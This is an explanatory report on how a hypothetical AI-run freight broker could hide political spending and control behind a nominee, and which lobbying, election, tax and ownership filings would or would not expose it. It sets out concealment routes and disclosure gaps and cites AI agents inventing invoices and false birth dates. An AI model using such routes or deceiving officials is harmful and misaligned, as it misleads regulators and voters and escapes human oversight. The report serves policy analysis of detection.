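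A political committee normally has to name only the company it pays, even if that company hires others. This rule does not apply if the company is not really independent of the committee. To judge independence, the FEC has asked whether the two are separate, whether they negotiated as unrelated parties would, and whether the company is free to serve other clients. In one case the complaint cites, 1996 Senate candidate Woody Jenkins paid for phone calls through his media firm because the business that made them had links to the white supremacist David Duke.

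The complaint relies on circumstantial evidence. A new company could be a genuine general contractor that hires specialists for one large client. The law is also disputed. In 2022, three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint against another committee. Campaign Legal Center acknowledges this but argues that they were wrong.

Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept in October but had earlier told Wired that its tactics were legal. The FEC lacked the quorum to act on the complaint. The allegation remains unproven, and it does not imply that an AI controls either company or that the super PACs hid their donors.

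### How often a filing gave the first clue

A routine filing gave the first clue in only one of the five cases, Global Energy Producers. In the two cases with foreign owners, filings listed a company name and an amount, and journalists found out who had taken part in the decision. FTX's filings were misleading, and the truth came out only after the company went bankrupt. FirstEnergy's gifts to Generation Now did not appear in the public election filings, and investigators got most of their evidence of a deal from people who talked or were recorded.

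Watchdogs have become good at spotting new companies that give large sums. In 2024 Campaign Legal Center complained about Ardleigh Impact, a company that gave almost $2.6 million within months of its incorporation (Washington Examiner's *Republicans pull cash through shell company acting illegally, complaint says*, 2024). In August 2026 the group accused a corporate shell of passing $470,000 to a super PAC in a Colorado primary (Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Alleges Straw Donor Secretly Funded Pop-up Super PAC Targeting Colorado*, 2026). In November CREW made a similar allegation about a new Alaska nonprofit, involving millions of dollars (*FEC should investigate Alaska nonprofit and super PAC’s apparent straw donor scheme*). These are all allegations, based largely on comparing the size of a donor's gift with how long the donor has existed and how much visible business it does.

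Pellworth, the fictional freight broker run by an AI, would easily pass that comparison because it has customers, revenue and a history, and it gives its own money. A large group of newly registered copies would be easier to notice, at least if they gave directly to super PACs.

Even a good clue may not lead the FEC to act. It already had a backlog of hundreds of cases in May 2026, according to NOTUS. Before the FEC lost its quorum, disagreements among its commissioners had stopped almost 30 investigations into Trump's campaign that its lawyers recommended, according to ABC News' *A new mystery firm enters Trump's orbit*. The Justice Department, not the FEC, brought the FirstEnergy, FTX and Parnas cases.

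These five cases also can't show how often concealment succeeds, because nobody can count the schemes that stayed hidden. For instance, FirstEnergy gave $1 million in 2017 to a group backing Jon Husted's campaign for governor, and the public learned of the gift only from records released years later, according to Floodlight's *Revealed*. Those records might never have come out without the bribery scandal.

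### What an AI-run firm would leave behind

An AI-controlled company would lack some of the people who exposed these schemes. Pellworth has no executives like Singh or Salame, who knew where the money came from and could get a lighter sentence by cooperating. It also has no owner like Tang or Zekelman who makes the decisions and might explain them to a reporter. Investigators could tap the nominee's phone for months without learning why Pellworth gave money.

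But most of the useful witnesses in the FirstEnergy case did not work for FirstEnergy. Longstreth worked for Householder, Clark and Cespedes were lobbyists, and Fehrman was helping the other side. Pellworth would also have to deal with outsiders. If its AI proposed an illegal bargain to a legislator or lobbyist, that person could report it or record the next call. Recruiting straw donors would carry the same risk. FTX could ask its own executives, but a company without staff would have to approach strangers, any of whom might go to the police.

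Outsiders are much less useful as witnesses if they know very little. Cespedes could describe a deal because he had helped make it. Pellworth's lobbyists may know only that a client dislikes a bill, and the nonprofits it funds may know only that a freight company sent a cheque. If so, they could truthfully tell a grand jury they had noticed nothing wrong.

Pellworth's logs could fill much of that gap. AI agents commonly work through written instructions, messages and calls to other software, all of which their operators can store. A complete log might show when the AI first noticed the freight bill, which responses it compared and why it chose to fund a particular nonprofit. FirstEnergy's couriers left investigators no electronic trail of the drafts, but an AI that edits a bill has to receive and produce text that its operator can store.

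Suppose investigators want to know whether Pellworth told Commerce Forward, the fictional nonprofit, to pass its $2 million to a super PAC. Bank records would show the payment but not any condition attached to it. An email from the AI might settle the question. Without one, the log might show whether the AI expected the money to reach the super PAC, but an expectation alone would not prove an agreement.

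Logs are imperfect evidence. The company may keep them only briefly, and an AI that controls its own storage might delete or alter them. Copies held by a cloud company or model provider would be harder to tamper with, but they may be incomplete or in another country. A model's written explanation for a decision also may not reflect what produced the decision, so a harmless explanation would not clear Pellworth.

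Investigators could rerun an AI's decision, which they cannot do with a human suspect. With the same model, instructions and data, they could remove the supervisor bill from the file and see whether the system still chose to spend money against Senator Dunmore. If it did not in most runs, that would be good evidence of motive. The test would be much weaker if the provider had since changed the model or part of the data was missing.

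Bank records are probably the most dependable evidence, because Pellworth cannot erase its bank's copy. They helped expose FTX and Parnas, and they would show payments to the nominee, lobbyists, nonprofits and advertising agencies. They would not show who or what ordered the payments unless the bank recorded how each instruction arrived. Even then, a login in the nominee's name would prove little about who was using it.

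Bankruptcy and lawsuits would still be ways to expose an AI-controlled company's hidden political spending. A trustee who took over Pellworth would gain access to its accounts and whatever logs remained, as FTX's new managers did. A trucking company that Pellworth hadn't paid could also demand documents in court for reasons unrelated to politics, much as Parnas's creditor did. But a profitable company that pays its bills might avoid both bankruptcy and lawsuits for years.

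Someone who starts an investigation would be the hardest to replace. Fehrman went to the FBI without waiting for a subpoena, whereas a log is useful only once somebody decides to read it. An AI could conceivably report wrongdoing, since Anthropic reported in 2025 that one of its models had emailed outsiders about apparent fraud during tests. But the system that planned the spending would be an unlikely informant. At Pellworth, the most likely informants are the nominee, who has signed everything and could face charges, and a lobbyist who has begun to wonder why the client can never explain its decisions.

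## How much lasting influence could an AI-controlled company gain?

A single AI-controlled company could probably win small, technical changes in the law, and some of those changes would outlast the company. Controlling an entire policy area would take either a group of companies that secretly share one controller or far more money than any openly AI-run business was earning by late 2026. How long the influence lasts depends less on the company's budget than on whether other people benefit from the changes.

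### What four budgets could buy

The table gives an estimate for each of four yearly budgets. Cells marked (J) are judgement, and the others come from public filings or published research. The fourth column applies Kang's formula for opposing a bill, with constants derived from the earlier example of Pellworth, the fictional AI-run freight broker. It assumes the bill would otherwise be certain to pass, the company spends its whole budget opposing it, and nobody else lobbies.

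| Yearly budget | Real spender of roughly that size | What the money pays for | Fall in the bill's chance (percentage points) | What the company could plausibly win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 million | The median listed company that lobbied in 1998–2006, at $164,000 a year | One outside lobbying firm at a typical fee | 0.55 | A small technical change that other firms already want (J) |
| $2 million | Wheatland Tube, which gave $1.75 million to a super PAC in 2018 | A lobbying firm and a large part of one trade association campaign (J) | 1.1 | An exemption or a later start date in one bill (J) |
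| $20 million | Amazon, which spent $17.9 million on lobbying in 2025 | In-house staff, several firms, dozens of clauses and some primaries (J) | 2.0 (J) | Several such changes a year, and perhaps a friendly law in one state (J) |
| $200 million | The whole crypto industry, which spent $170 million on the 2026 congressional races | All of the above in many states, plus a national super PAC (J) | 3.9 (J) | A federal law on a subject few voters care about (J) |

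The last two figures in the fourth column are marked as judgement because they apply the formula to sums far larger than those Kang studied. Each tenfold increase in the budget slightly less than doubles the effect on a single bill, so $200 million has only about seven times the effect of $0.2 million.

A large budget is more useful when spread across many bills. Kang estimates that spending $66,000 against a bill that was otherwise certain to pass lowers its chance of passing by 0.4 percentage points. A company would have to spend $16.5 million opposing 250 such bills to expect to stop one. At that rate, $20 million a year would stop about one bill a year, and $2 million a year would stop one every eight years. No company has 250 such bills to oppose, and most bills would probably fail anyway. If each bill had only a one in ten chance of passing, stopping one would cost ten times as much.

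The last column shows more influence than this arithmetic implies because companies usually win as part of a coalition. If Pellworth's trade association gets small brokers an exemption, Pellworth benefits whether or not its own $2 million made the difference.

The two largest budgets also have some dramatic precedents, but these should be given less weight because legal spending was not the only factor. FirstEnergy got its nuclear bailout for about $18 million a year, but it paid bribes. The crypto industry got its stablecoin law after spending heavily in one election, but the president also wanted that law.

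AI-run businesses are nowhere near earning even the smallest of these budgets. In late November 2026, three of the newest models started 15 businesses in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test by Andon Labs, a company that studies such businesses, and every one lost money. Over 77 hours, the businesses made $825.91 from 12 sales and lost a total of $2,742 before computing costs (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). An AI-run shop in San Francisco had used up $40,000 of its $100,000 by September (Slashdot, 2026, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*). An AI-run café in Stockholm took in $5,700 in roughly its first month (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*), and in November it still had fewer than ten purchases on most days (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). AI models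 have done better with vending machines, and the best could run real ones at a profit by the end of 2025 (technews, 2026, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*). In the simulated year of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the top model turned $500 into about $15,500, which in real money would pay a typical lobbying firm for about a month.

An AI could also take over an existing business. Skyfall AI bought three for its AI agent to run. One has since increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, while another is still 3% below where it was at purchase, according to *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026). These are not AI-controlled companies in the sense used here, because Skyfall AI says that a human owner still sets the direction. But if a firm's managers gradually stopped making decisions, the AI running it would keep the firm's customers and perhaps its lobbyists.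 If such a firm spent 1% of its revenue on politics, it would need revenue of $20 billion for the largest budget and $20 million for the smallest, a level many freight brokers reach.

### Why companies that lobby keep lobbying

Few companies lobby, but those that do usually continue from year to year. *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2013) followed 3,260 listed American companies from 1998 to 2006 and found that only 10% lobbied at any point. A company that lobbied in one year had a 92% chance of lobbying in the next, and 96% of each year's lobbying spending came from companies that had lobbied the year before. If the 92% rate stayed constant, 43% of the companies lobbying today would lobby every year for the next ten years.

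Large companies have reasons to lobby every year, so these figures alone don't show that past lobbying leads to future lobbying. Kerr and his co-authors therefore controlled for size, research spending, competition from imports and other differences between firms. Having lobbied the year before still raised a company's chance of lobbying by 44 percentage points in one model and 65 in another.

The limit on H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled workers from abroad, fell sharply in 2004 because an earlier law expired. Companies that already lobbied on other subjects began lobbying on the visas too. Companies that relied heavily on the visas but had not been lobbying still did not start.

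Kerr and colleagues attribute this to the cost of getting started. A new company has to find lobbyists, teach them about its business, and work out who its allies and opponents are. It also gets better at lobbying with practice. The median newcomer that kept lobbying spent $74,000 at first and built up to about $200,000 a year.

The issues that companies lobby on change much more than the set of companies lobbying. From one year to the next, 60% of the firms that kept lobbying reported a different set of issues. They keep a political operation that they can use on new issues. Pellworth might start with the bill on human supervisors and, win or lose, then use the same lobbyists and contacts to oppose a registry of AI agents.

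AI could make it cheaper to start lobbying, since much of the start-up cost is research. But it would do the same for Pellworth's opponents, including firms that have never lobbied. Kerr and colleagues argue that the barriers to entry keep the same firms lobbying and so help to keep policy stable. LSE (2015), summarising the same research, adds that some laws may have passed because they benefited firms that were already lobbying. If AI lowers the barriers for everyone, an AI-controlled company will find it easier to start lobbying but harder to keep other firms out.

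### What makes influence last, and what ends it

*Durable influence* is influence that survives a change of majority, public exposure or the loss of the money that bought it. A company can lobby for decades without gaining it.

A law can give a company lasting influence because repealing it requires winning at every stage of the legislative process. An exemption for small brokers could last simply because Congress has other things to do, as the old telephone tax did. But regulations are easier to change than statutes, and a clause with an expiry date needs new support every few years.

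Allied firms do even more to make a company's influence last. Ohio's coal subsidy outlived the bribery scandal by five years, probably in part because some of its beneficiaries had done nothing wrong. If Pellworth's exemption also saved 5,000 ordinary brokers from hiring a supervisor, those brokers would defend it after Pellworth had gone, many of them with good arguments.

Hiring former officials gives a company access, but their connections lose value when the politicians they worked for leave office, so the company would have to keep hiring other former officials. One who is good at the job might also notice that nobody at Pellworth can explain its decisions.

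Local jobs could protect a company because a legislator would have trouble attacking a large local employer, whoever runs it. AI-run businesses do hire people. The AI agent Luna hired two full-time workers at the San Francisco shop, though Andon Labs is their legal employer (Fortune, 2026). Pellworth has only a nominee and some contractors, so few voters would miss it. An AI-controlled company with warehouses in 40 congressional districts would be much better protected.

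Suppose that after five years Pellworth has an exemption in federal law, a favorable definition in a Department of Transportation rule, a respected place in its trade association and a super PAC that politicians fear. Then a court freezes its accounts. Politicians stop fearing the super PAC once they know it will get no more money, and the association finds another member to draft its papers. But the exemption and the definition stay in force until Congress or the department changes them.

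Public exposure would do more damage than frozen accounts, because it would give politicians a reason to reconsider the exemption. How much more depends on who else benefits from it. Dunmore, the fictional senator whom Pellworth opposed, could easily get a hearing on an AI that had secretly lobbied Congress, but she might still struggle to repeal a clause that saves money for thousands of small businesses.

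Rivals and public opinion can limit a company's influence even without a scandal. The AI super PACs faced opposition from both in 2026, but a company with narrow, dull aims would attract less.

### Cheap analysis and drafting

People began testing AI as a lobbyist within weeks of ChatGPT's release. *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) tested whether an OpenAI model could tell if a bill mattered to a company, given a summary of the bill and a description of the company. The model was right in 75.1% of 485 cases, while always answering "no" would have been right in 70.9%. OpenAI's previous model was right in 52.2%. Nay later became an advocate of Delaware's proposal.

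The model also drafted letters to the bills' sponsors. Its first letter for the drugmaker Alkermes supported a bill to negotiate drug prices and suggested changes that would not have helped the company much. Nay then told it to seek profits for the company and to present its requests as serving broader purposes. The next letter included a request that the government consider the cost of developing drugs.

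Around the same time, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier described a more ambitious system in Schneier on Security's *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy*. It would look for legislators who had influence over their leaders but attracted few lobbyists. It could also work in every state at once, whereas human lobbying firms tend to stay in one. They thought the richest organisations would benefit most, because lobbying would still require insiders and people would still have to supply the money. Their follow-up on the same site, *Defending against AI Lobbyists*, described such systems as tools directed by people. An AI-controlled company would have its own money and nobody directing it, but it would still need insiders.

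Today's models are far better than the one Nay tested, and reading every bill in 50 states is now a fairly ordinary task for them. They are less reliable at producing finished professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A wrong figure in a cost estimate can make a legislator stop trusting a lobbyist, so Pellworth would still want a person to check its papers.

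Cheap research would probably help a company most with small clauses that nobody else has studied, and less with major bills, where every side already has a good analysis and is competing for the same few meetings.

### Mass comments

AI may already have helped influence a vote on a regulation. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency rejected proposed fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency normally gets a handful of comments on a proposal, but it received more than 20,000 opposing this one through CiviClick, which sells an "AI-powered" advocacy platform, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

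The agency's staff found the emails suspicious and asked roughly 175 of the senders whether they had written them. Five replied, and three said they had not, according to Planning. Five replies are too few to estimate how many comments were fake, and the agency did not conclude that AI had written them. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people, which would mean about one in 25 sent a comment.

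Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. But a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if the board adopted such a rule, and the consultant who ran the campaign said that almost 40 local governments had opposed it. The board voted 7 to 5, and one changed vote would have produced a tie, so the emails could have mattered even if they persuaded only one member.

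The consultant did not say who had paid. In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California prosecutors to investigate this campaign and another one, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) from the Sierra Club, which had supported the rule. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes seemingly fake comments against renewable energy in several American communities. People directed the California campaign, and nothing suggests that an AI-controlled company was behind any of the others.

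Large numbers of comments are less useful with federal agencies. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026), by former federal officials Marcum and Paine, found that a proposed federal rule rarely attracts 100,000 comments. It also points out that the law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. A comment matters if it contains a new argument or new information.

A flood of comments can still give an official political cover. In 2017 the industry group Broadband for America spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally (Fortune, 2021). Half a million fake letters also went to Congress. According to internal documents, the aim was to give the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The campaign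 helped an official who could use that cover, much as lobbyists in Hall and Deardorff's account subsidise their allies. New York's attorney general published the evidence in 2021, more than three years after the repeal.

At under 50 cents a message, a company with $2 million a year could have paid for almost half of that campaign before modern AI existed. Mass comments were already affordable, so AI mainly helps by making each one look different. Agencies are likely to discount mass comments further as they learn that AI can do this. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require every agency to adopt a policy on computer-generated and mass comments.

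Pellworth might do better with one honest comment that uses its own records to show that a proposed rule would delay a million loads a year. The agency would have to address that argument. A small local board that rarely hears from anyone would be much easier to overwhelm than the agency.

### Patience

An AI-controlled company could pursue the same political aims for decades. Human-run companies change direction when executives leave, and many drop a campaign after it fails twice. Since experience seems to make lobbying more effective, a company that keeps lobbying should gradually get better value for its money.

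Pursuing influence over many years requires an AI that stays consistent, which current systems do not always manage. An AI running a Stockholm café ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Landymore reports that an Andon Labs employee suggested earlier orders had dropped out of the text the model could take in. Better record-keeping can fix this kind of forgetting. It is less clear what would happen to a 20-year political plan if the company replaced its model every year, as most users of AI do now or will soon have to. A new model might disagree with the old plan.

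### Many companies with one controller

Several companies that agree are more convincing than one, as long as they seem independent. Suppose a legislator thinks a company is 1.5 times as likely to write a letter making a certain claim if the claim is true as if it is false. Ten independent letters should multiply the odds that the claim is true by 1.5^10, or about 58. If one AI wrote all ten, they should count as one letter and multiply the odds by only 1.5. A legislator who doesn't know that one AI controls all ten companies will be much too confident in the claim.

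Similarly, one payer in the net neutrality campaign was behind millions of comments that seemed to come from different people. Registrations, addresses and bank accounts make companies harder to fake than comments, and also lead officials to take them more seriously.

Coordinated companies would be expensive to run if each one lobbied for itself. A typical newcomer in the Kerr data initially spent $74,000 on lobbying, so $2 million would cover 27 companies and $20 million would cover 270. Each company would also need its own human lobbyists, any of whom might share information with the others. Joining one trade association and voting together would cost the companies far less.

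Whether the group would last longer than a single company depends on whether exposing one member exposes the others. Suppose each company has a 5% chance of exposure in any year. If there are 40 companies and each is exposed separately, the group loses about two a year and can replace them. If exposing one exposes all of them, the chance that the whole group falls within a year is 87%, compared with 5% for a company operating alone. Hoel and Aguirre's worry about copies is therefore strongest where company records don't reveal who is in control, because with good records each added company makes the whole group more likely to be exposed.

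### What money and software can't easily replace

Legislators and their staff want to deal with people they trust, so an AI-controlled company has to hire such people, but it cannot supervise them in person. At the San Francisco shop, for example, a clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that he sometimes ignored the AI's instructions because he did not want to leave the shop floor unattended, and said it was "almost like I'm running the store", according to Slashdot. A lobbyist could likewise tell Pellworth that a meeting went well when it did not. The AI could compare the lobbyist's account with how the legislator later voted, but most of a lobbyist's work leaves no record.

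Pellworth also has no voters of its own. A union or a large employer can remind a senator how many of its members or workers live in the state, and they will still live there after the election. Pellworth uses super PAC spending as a substitute, which it has to repeat every two years.

Some AI systems would get their companies into legal trouble. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven models each received $300, a computer, and instructions to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours, and one invoiced strangers for $12,431 of work it had not done. Faisal reports that in the Andon Labs test, Google's model twice entered made-up birth dates on forms, while Anthropic's refused to. An AI that behaved like Google's might well put false statements in a lobbying report or an FEC filing, which could get the company investigated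 long before it had any influence. Companies run by more careful models would last longer, though a model that refuses to give a false birth date may also refuse to work through a nominee.

Richer opponents would have AI as well. The US Chamber of Commerce spends about seven times Pellworth's whole political budget on lobbying alone, and it can use the same models to read bills. When both sides can analyse bills at little cost, the advantage returns to the side with more money, better contacts and more voters. An AI-controlled company therefore gains most on issues where it has no organised opponent.

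### Entrenched or minor?

Political influence levels off if a group of AI-controlled companies wins new advantages at a steady rate and loses a fixed share of them each year. Suppose the group wins two useful clauses a year and loses a quarter of the clauses it holds to repeal, expiry or new rules. Its total will settle at eight, where yearly losses equal yearly gains. If it loses only 5% a year, the total will settle at 40. The group's influence can keep growing and become entrenched if the clauses it already holds make new ones easier to win or old ones harder to lose.

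Pellworth's special aims would arguably entrench its influence. Without a registry of AI agents, nobody can easily find companies that share a controller. Weak checks on ownership make such companies easier to form. Slow enforcement gives them more years of profit to spend on lobbying before anyone intervenes. Lobbying for these aims is also fairly cheap, because they mostly require that nothing change, and no single step requires an AI to do anything illegal or even unusual. By the time the public wanted to act, reformers would have to pass new laws over the opposition of thousands of businesses, without knowing which of them were run by AI.

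The case for minor influence is that lobbying achieves little. Even $20 million changes the chance of passage by only about two percentage points for a bill that would otherwise pass, and the clauses that are cheapest to win are ones that ordinary businesses want anyway. If Pellworth and the small brokers both want an exemption, the AI has added very little. Where an AI's interests differ from those of human-run firms, such as on legal standing for AI, most voters oppose it, and one well-publicised scandal could undo years of work. AI-controlled companies would also have conflicting interests. An AI-run freight broker wants higher broker fees, while an AI-run trucking company wants lower ones, and neither has any obvious reason to pay for the other's lobbying.

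The two cases rest on different assumptions about three matters of fact. The first is whether AI-controlled companies would cooperate. Copies of one system with shared goals might, but separate systems that different people set up to make money probably would not. The second is whether investigators who found one company could find the rest. The third is whether AI will lower the cost of opposing a clause as much as the cost of getting it passed. Watchdogs can also use AI to read every bill, but nobody profits from watching for small clauses.

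On present evidence, any single company is much more likely to gain only minor influence. AI-run businesses can't yet pay for a lobbyist, and even human-run industries with hundreds of millions of dollars often lose political fights. Entrenchment is less likely, but it could happen without anyone winning a large political fight. It requires only that companies share a controller, make money and remain hard to connect with one another, and hiding the connections is already fairly easy.

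AI companies might first become entrenched in a small jurisdiction that earns money from registering companies. If they came to pay a tenth of the roughly $2 billion that Delaware collects from companies each year, legislators who wanted to close the scheme would have to replace about $200 million a year. The state would then have its own reason to keep AI companies, and the companies would hardly need to lobby. The Delaware draft has an expiry date, so lawmakers would at least have to vote again before the state came to depend on the money.

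## Which filings would show the money, and which would show that an AI is in control?

US filings would show part of an AI-controlled company's political money, but no federal form on lobbying, elections or ownership has a line for reporting that an AI makes the decisions. Pellworth Freight, the fictional broker run by an AI behind a nominee, spends $10 million a year on politics, and public filings would connect its name to $4.6 million of that. The rules on reporting who controls a company require a human's name, and since August 2026 the main federal rule has permanently excluded companies formed in the United States.

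### Lobbying reports

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a lobbying firm must register each client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter for lobbying. A company with lobbyists on its own staff must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. According to the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), registration is due within 45 days of hiring someone to lobby or of that person's second contact with an official, whichever comes first. Reports are due 20 days after each quarter ends.

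A quarterly lobbying report lists the client, the lobbyists, the issues, the houses of Congress and agencies they contacted, and the amount of money, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It does not include which officials the lobbyists met, what the client asked for, or which side the client was on.

A lobbyist, for this purpose, is a paid individual who contacts officials more than once and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. Background research counts towards the 20% if the researcher means it for use in a contact. In the guidance's example, two lawyers at a firm work for the same client. One makes the calls to officials but spends only 15% of her time on lobbying, while the other spends 25% but never contacts an official. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register the client, regardless of how much the firm earns.

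An AI could easily take the second lawyer's place. Its work would not count towards anyone's 20%, so a person who made a few calls using papers the AI had written might never legally count as a lobbyist. If the AI emailed congressional staff itself, a literal reading of the law suggests that nobody would have to register, because an AI is not an individual. This gap does not affect Pellworth's outside firm, whose lobbyists are people who lobby full time.

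Canada sets its lobbying threshold in hours instead of as a share of time. In January 2026 it cut the threshold for companies and nonprofits from 32 hours of lobbying in four weeks to eight (Ganguly, 2026, *When “Business as Usual” Becomes Lobbying*). The lower threshold covers many more organisations, but hours are an awkward measure of lobbying by software that can draft a week's worth of papers in minutes.

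A registered company must report what it spends on lobbying research and preparation, including work by staff who are not lobbyists, so it should arguably include the cost of running its AI. But if $50 of computing replaces $5,000 of staff time, the company will report less spending for the same amount of lobbying.

### Who stands behind the client

The Lobbying Disclosure Act tries to identify outsiders who pay for and direct a client's lobbying. Pellworth's $1.4 million to the Freight Brokers' Council, its fictional trade association, far exceeds the threshold of $5,000 a quarter, so the Council has to list Pellworth as an affiliated organisation if Pellworth also actively participates in the lobbying. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House say that paying dues or answering an occasional technical question is not active participation, but serving on a committee responsible for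 lobbying decisions is.

Pellworth sits on such a committee, so the Council has to list it, either in the registration or as a member on its website. The Council has to use the registration if Pellworth plans or controls the lobbying "in major part", which the guidance generally takes to mean at least 20%. Pellworth would probably stay below that if it drafted one clause among many. Even the registration would give only Pellworth's name and address, because the Council has to state how much an affiliate paid only if the affiliate is foreign.

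A registration must name any foreign entity that owns at least 20% of the client, or that controls, directs or finances a major part of the client's activities. In the guidance's example, a chain of three foreign companies owns the client, and the lobbying firm has to name all three. If a Canadian bought Pellworth, the new owner would appear on the form. But the form has no equivalent question about Americans, so the lobbying firm does not have to say who owns or runs Pellworth now.

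Congressional staff have a similar right to ask. A lobbyist who phones an office must, on request, name the client and say whether it is foreign. Staff can also ask who makes the client's decisions, but the law does not require an answer.

The guidance describes the Act's policy as disclosing the "real parties in interest", and it lets a parent company that really controls its subsidiaries' lobbyists register as their employer. This would help an investigator if one corporation owned ten AI-controlled companies, but not if the ten had separate owners on paper and shared only an AI, because there would be no parent company to register.

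### Election reports

Pellworth's own advertisements would be the easiest part of its spending to find. According to the FEC's *Reporting independent expenditures on Form 5*, a company must file once it spends more than $250 on an election in a calendar year. It must report within 48 hours if its spending reaches $10,000, or within 24 hours if it reaches $1,000 in the last 20 days before the election. These deadlines are counted from when the advertisement runs, so a campaign that the AI planned in March could stay undisclosed until October.

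Radio and television stations must also post online who bought political airtime and what they paid. For advertisements about federal candidates or important national issues, the file must include the buyer's chief executives or directors. Pellworth's entry would probably name the nominee, which few other public records in this example would do.

The super PAC that received $3 million from Pellworth must name the company but not its owners, because Pellworth is taxed as a corporation. Gifts from some other LLCs count as gifts from their owners, so an LLC must tell the super PAC whom to name. According to the FEC's *Commission adopts sample donor response form for contributions by LLCs* (2025), a super PAC that uses the agency's sample form to ask for any missing details has made its "best efforts" and complied with the law.

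The FEC has been lenient about such details. Nossaman's *Donors and Super PACs Beware* describes a case in which commissioners found that a super PAC should have checked whether it had to attribute two LLCs' gifts to their owners. The commissioners fined neither the super PAC nor the LLCs.

Straw donor law would not expose the AI either, because it concerns whose money was given, regardless of who decided to give it. *Court Upholds FEC Treatment of LLC Contributions* reports that under FEC precedent, money deposited in a company's account and then used for contributions is the company's own. Pellworth earned its money by moving freight, so it is the true source of its contributions even if no human at the company knew about them.

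A nonprofit may also run broadcast advertisements that mention a candidate shortly before an election but don't urge a vote. The statute seems as strict about these as the Crossroads GPS ruling was about advertisements that do urge a vote. It requires the nonprofit to name everyone who gave $1,000 or more, or those who gave to a separate account for such advertisements, according to the FEC's summary of *Van Hollen v. FEC*. Pellworth's gift to the fictional Open Roads Alliance stays out of the report only because an FEC regulation, which an appeals court upheld in 2016, narrowed the requirement for incorporated groups.

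Election reports also contain less about company donors than about individual donors. A committee has to list an individual donor's occupation and employer, but it does not have to list a company's owners, managers, line of business or number of employees.

### Tax returns, foreign agents and shareholders

A nonprofit's tax return, Form 990, is due four and a half months after the group's financial year ends, or ten and a half months with an extension. It names directors and senior staff, lists the best-paid contractors and describes political activity, including payments to super PACs. An investigator could therefore use both groups' filings to confirm that the fictional Commerce Forward gave $2.5 million to the Heartland Voters Fund. The public return would not name Commerce Forward's own donors.

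Trade associations file the same return. They must also generally either pay a tax or tell members what share of their dues went to lobbying, because members cannot deduct that share. The notice goes to members, and Pellworth's tax return is confidential, so none of these documents shows the public what Pellworth paid.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act, which is more demanding, covers people who do political work in the United States at the direction or request of a foreign government, party, company or individual. They must register with the Justice Department within ten days and file details every six months, including which officials they contacted. But a lobbyist for a private foreign client can usually register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead, provided that no foreign government or party is the main beneficiary. Pellworth has American owners and an American office, so neither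 it nor its software is a foreign principal.

Listed US companies do not have to tell shareholders how much they spend on politics. Since 2015 Congress has repeatedly used spending bills to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, from completing a rule requiring this disclosure. Companies must disclose anything material to investors, but for most large firms $10 million is too small to count as material. Some publish their political spending voluntarily, often after pressure from shareholders. British companies need shareholders' approval to give more than £5,000 a year in political donations.

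SEC filings reveal more about control. A listed company must name its directors, its top executives and anyone with voting power over more than 5% of its shares. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the accounts. These rules would make it hard for a listed company to conceal AI control by using a single nominee, but they would not expose a firm whose real executives approve whatever an AI recommends. Such a firm might list heavy reliance on AI among its business risks, as many human-run companies already do.

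### What happened to the federal ownership register

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was the closest the United States had come to a national record of who controls its companies. According to Leddy's *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*, the Act initially required a large range of businesses to report their owners, officers and other controllers to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit. Investigators could use the information, but it was not public.

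FinCEN exempted US-formed companies from beneficial ownership reporting in an interim rule in March 2025. A final rule with limited changes took effect on 14 August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. The U.S. Department of the Treasury announced in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that FinCEN will also delete what US persons had already reported.

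A company formed abroad still has to report if it registers to do business in a US state, unless another exemption applies. But it can leave out owners who are US persons. For example, if an AI-run Marshall Islands company with an American owner registers in Ohio, it has to file a report, but the report might not name any owners.

The exemption may not last. Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* says the rule is "not necessarily" the end of the Act for domestic companies. The statute is still in force, so a later administration could restore the requirement by changing the rule, though it would have to collect the deleted information again.

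Even the original version probably would not have revealed that an AI controlled Pellworth. It defined a beneficial owner as an individual who owned at least 25% of a company or had "substantial control" over it, and FinCEN counted senior officers as having such control. Pellworth would have correctly reported its nominee as manager, along with any large owners, and provided their dates of birth, addresses and identity documents.

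The Act's drafters had humans in mind even when they wrote its provision on nominees. A company was supposed to leave out anyone acting as a nominee for "another individual" and report that other individual instead. Because an AI is not an individual, Pellworth would still have listed its nominee, and an investigator who checked the form would have found a real person with legal authority.

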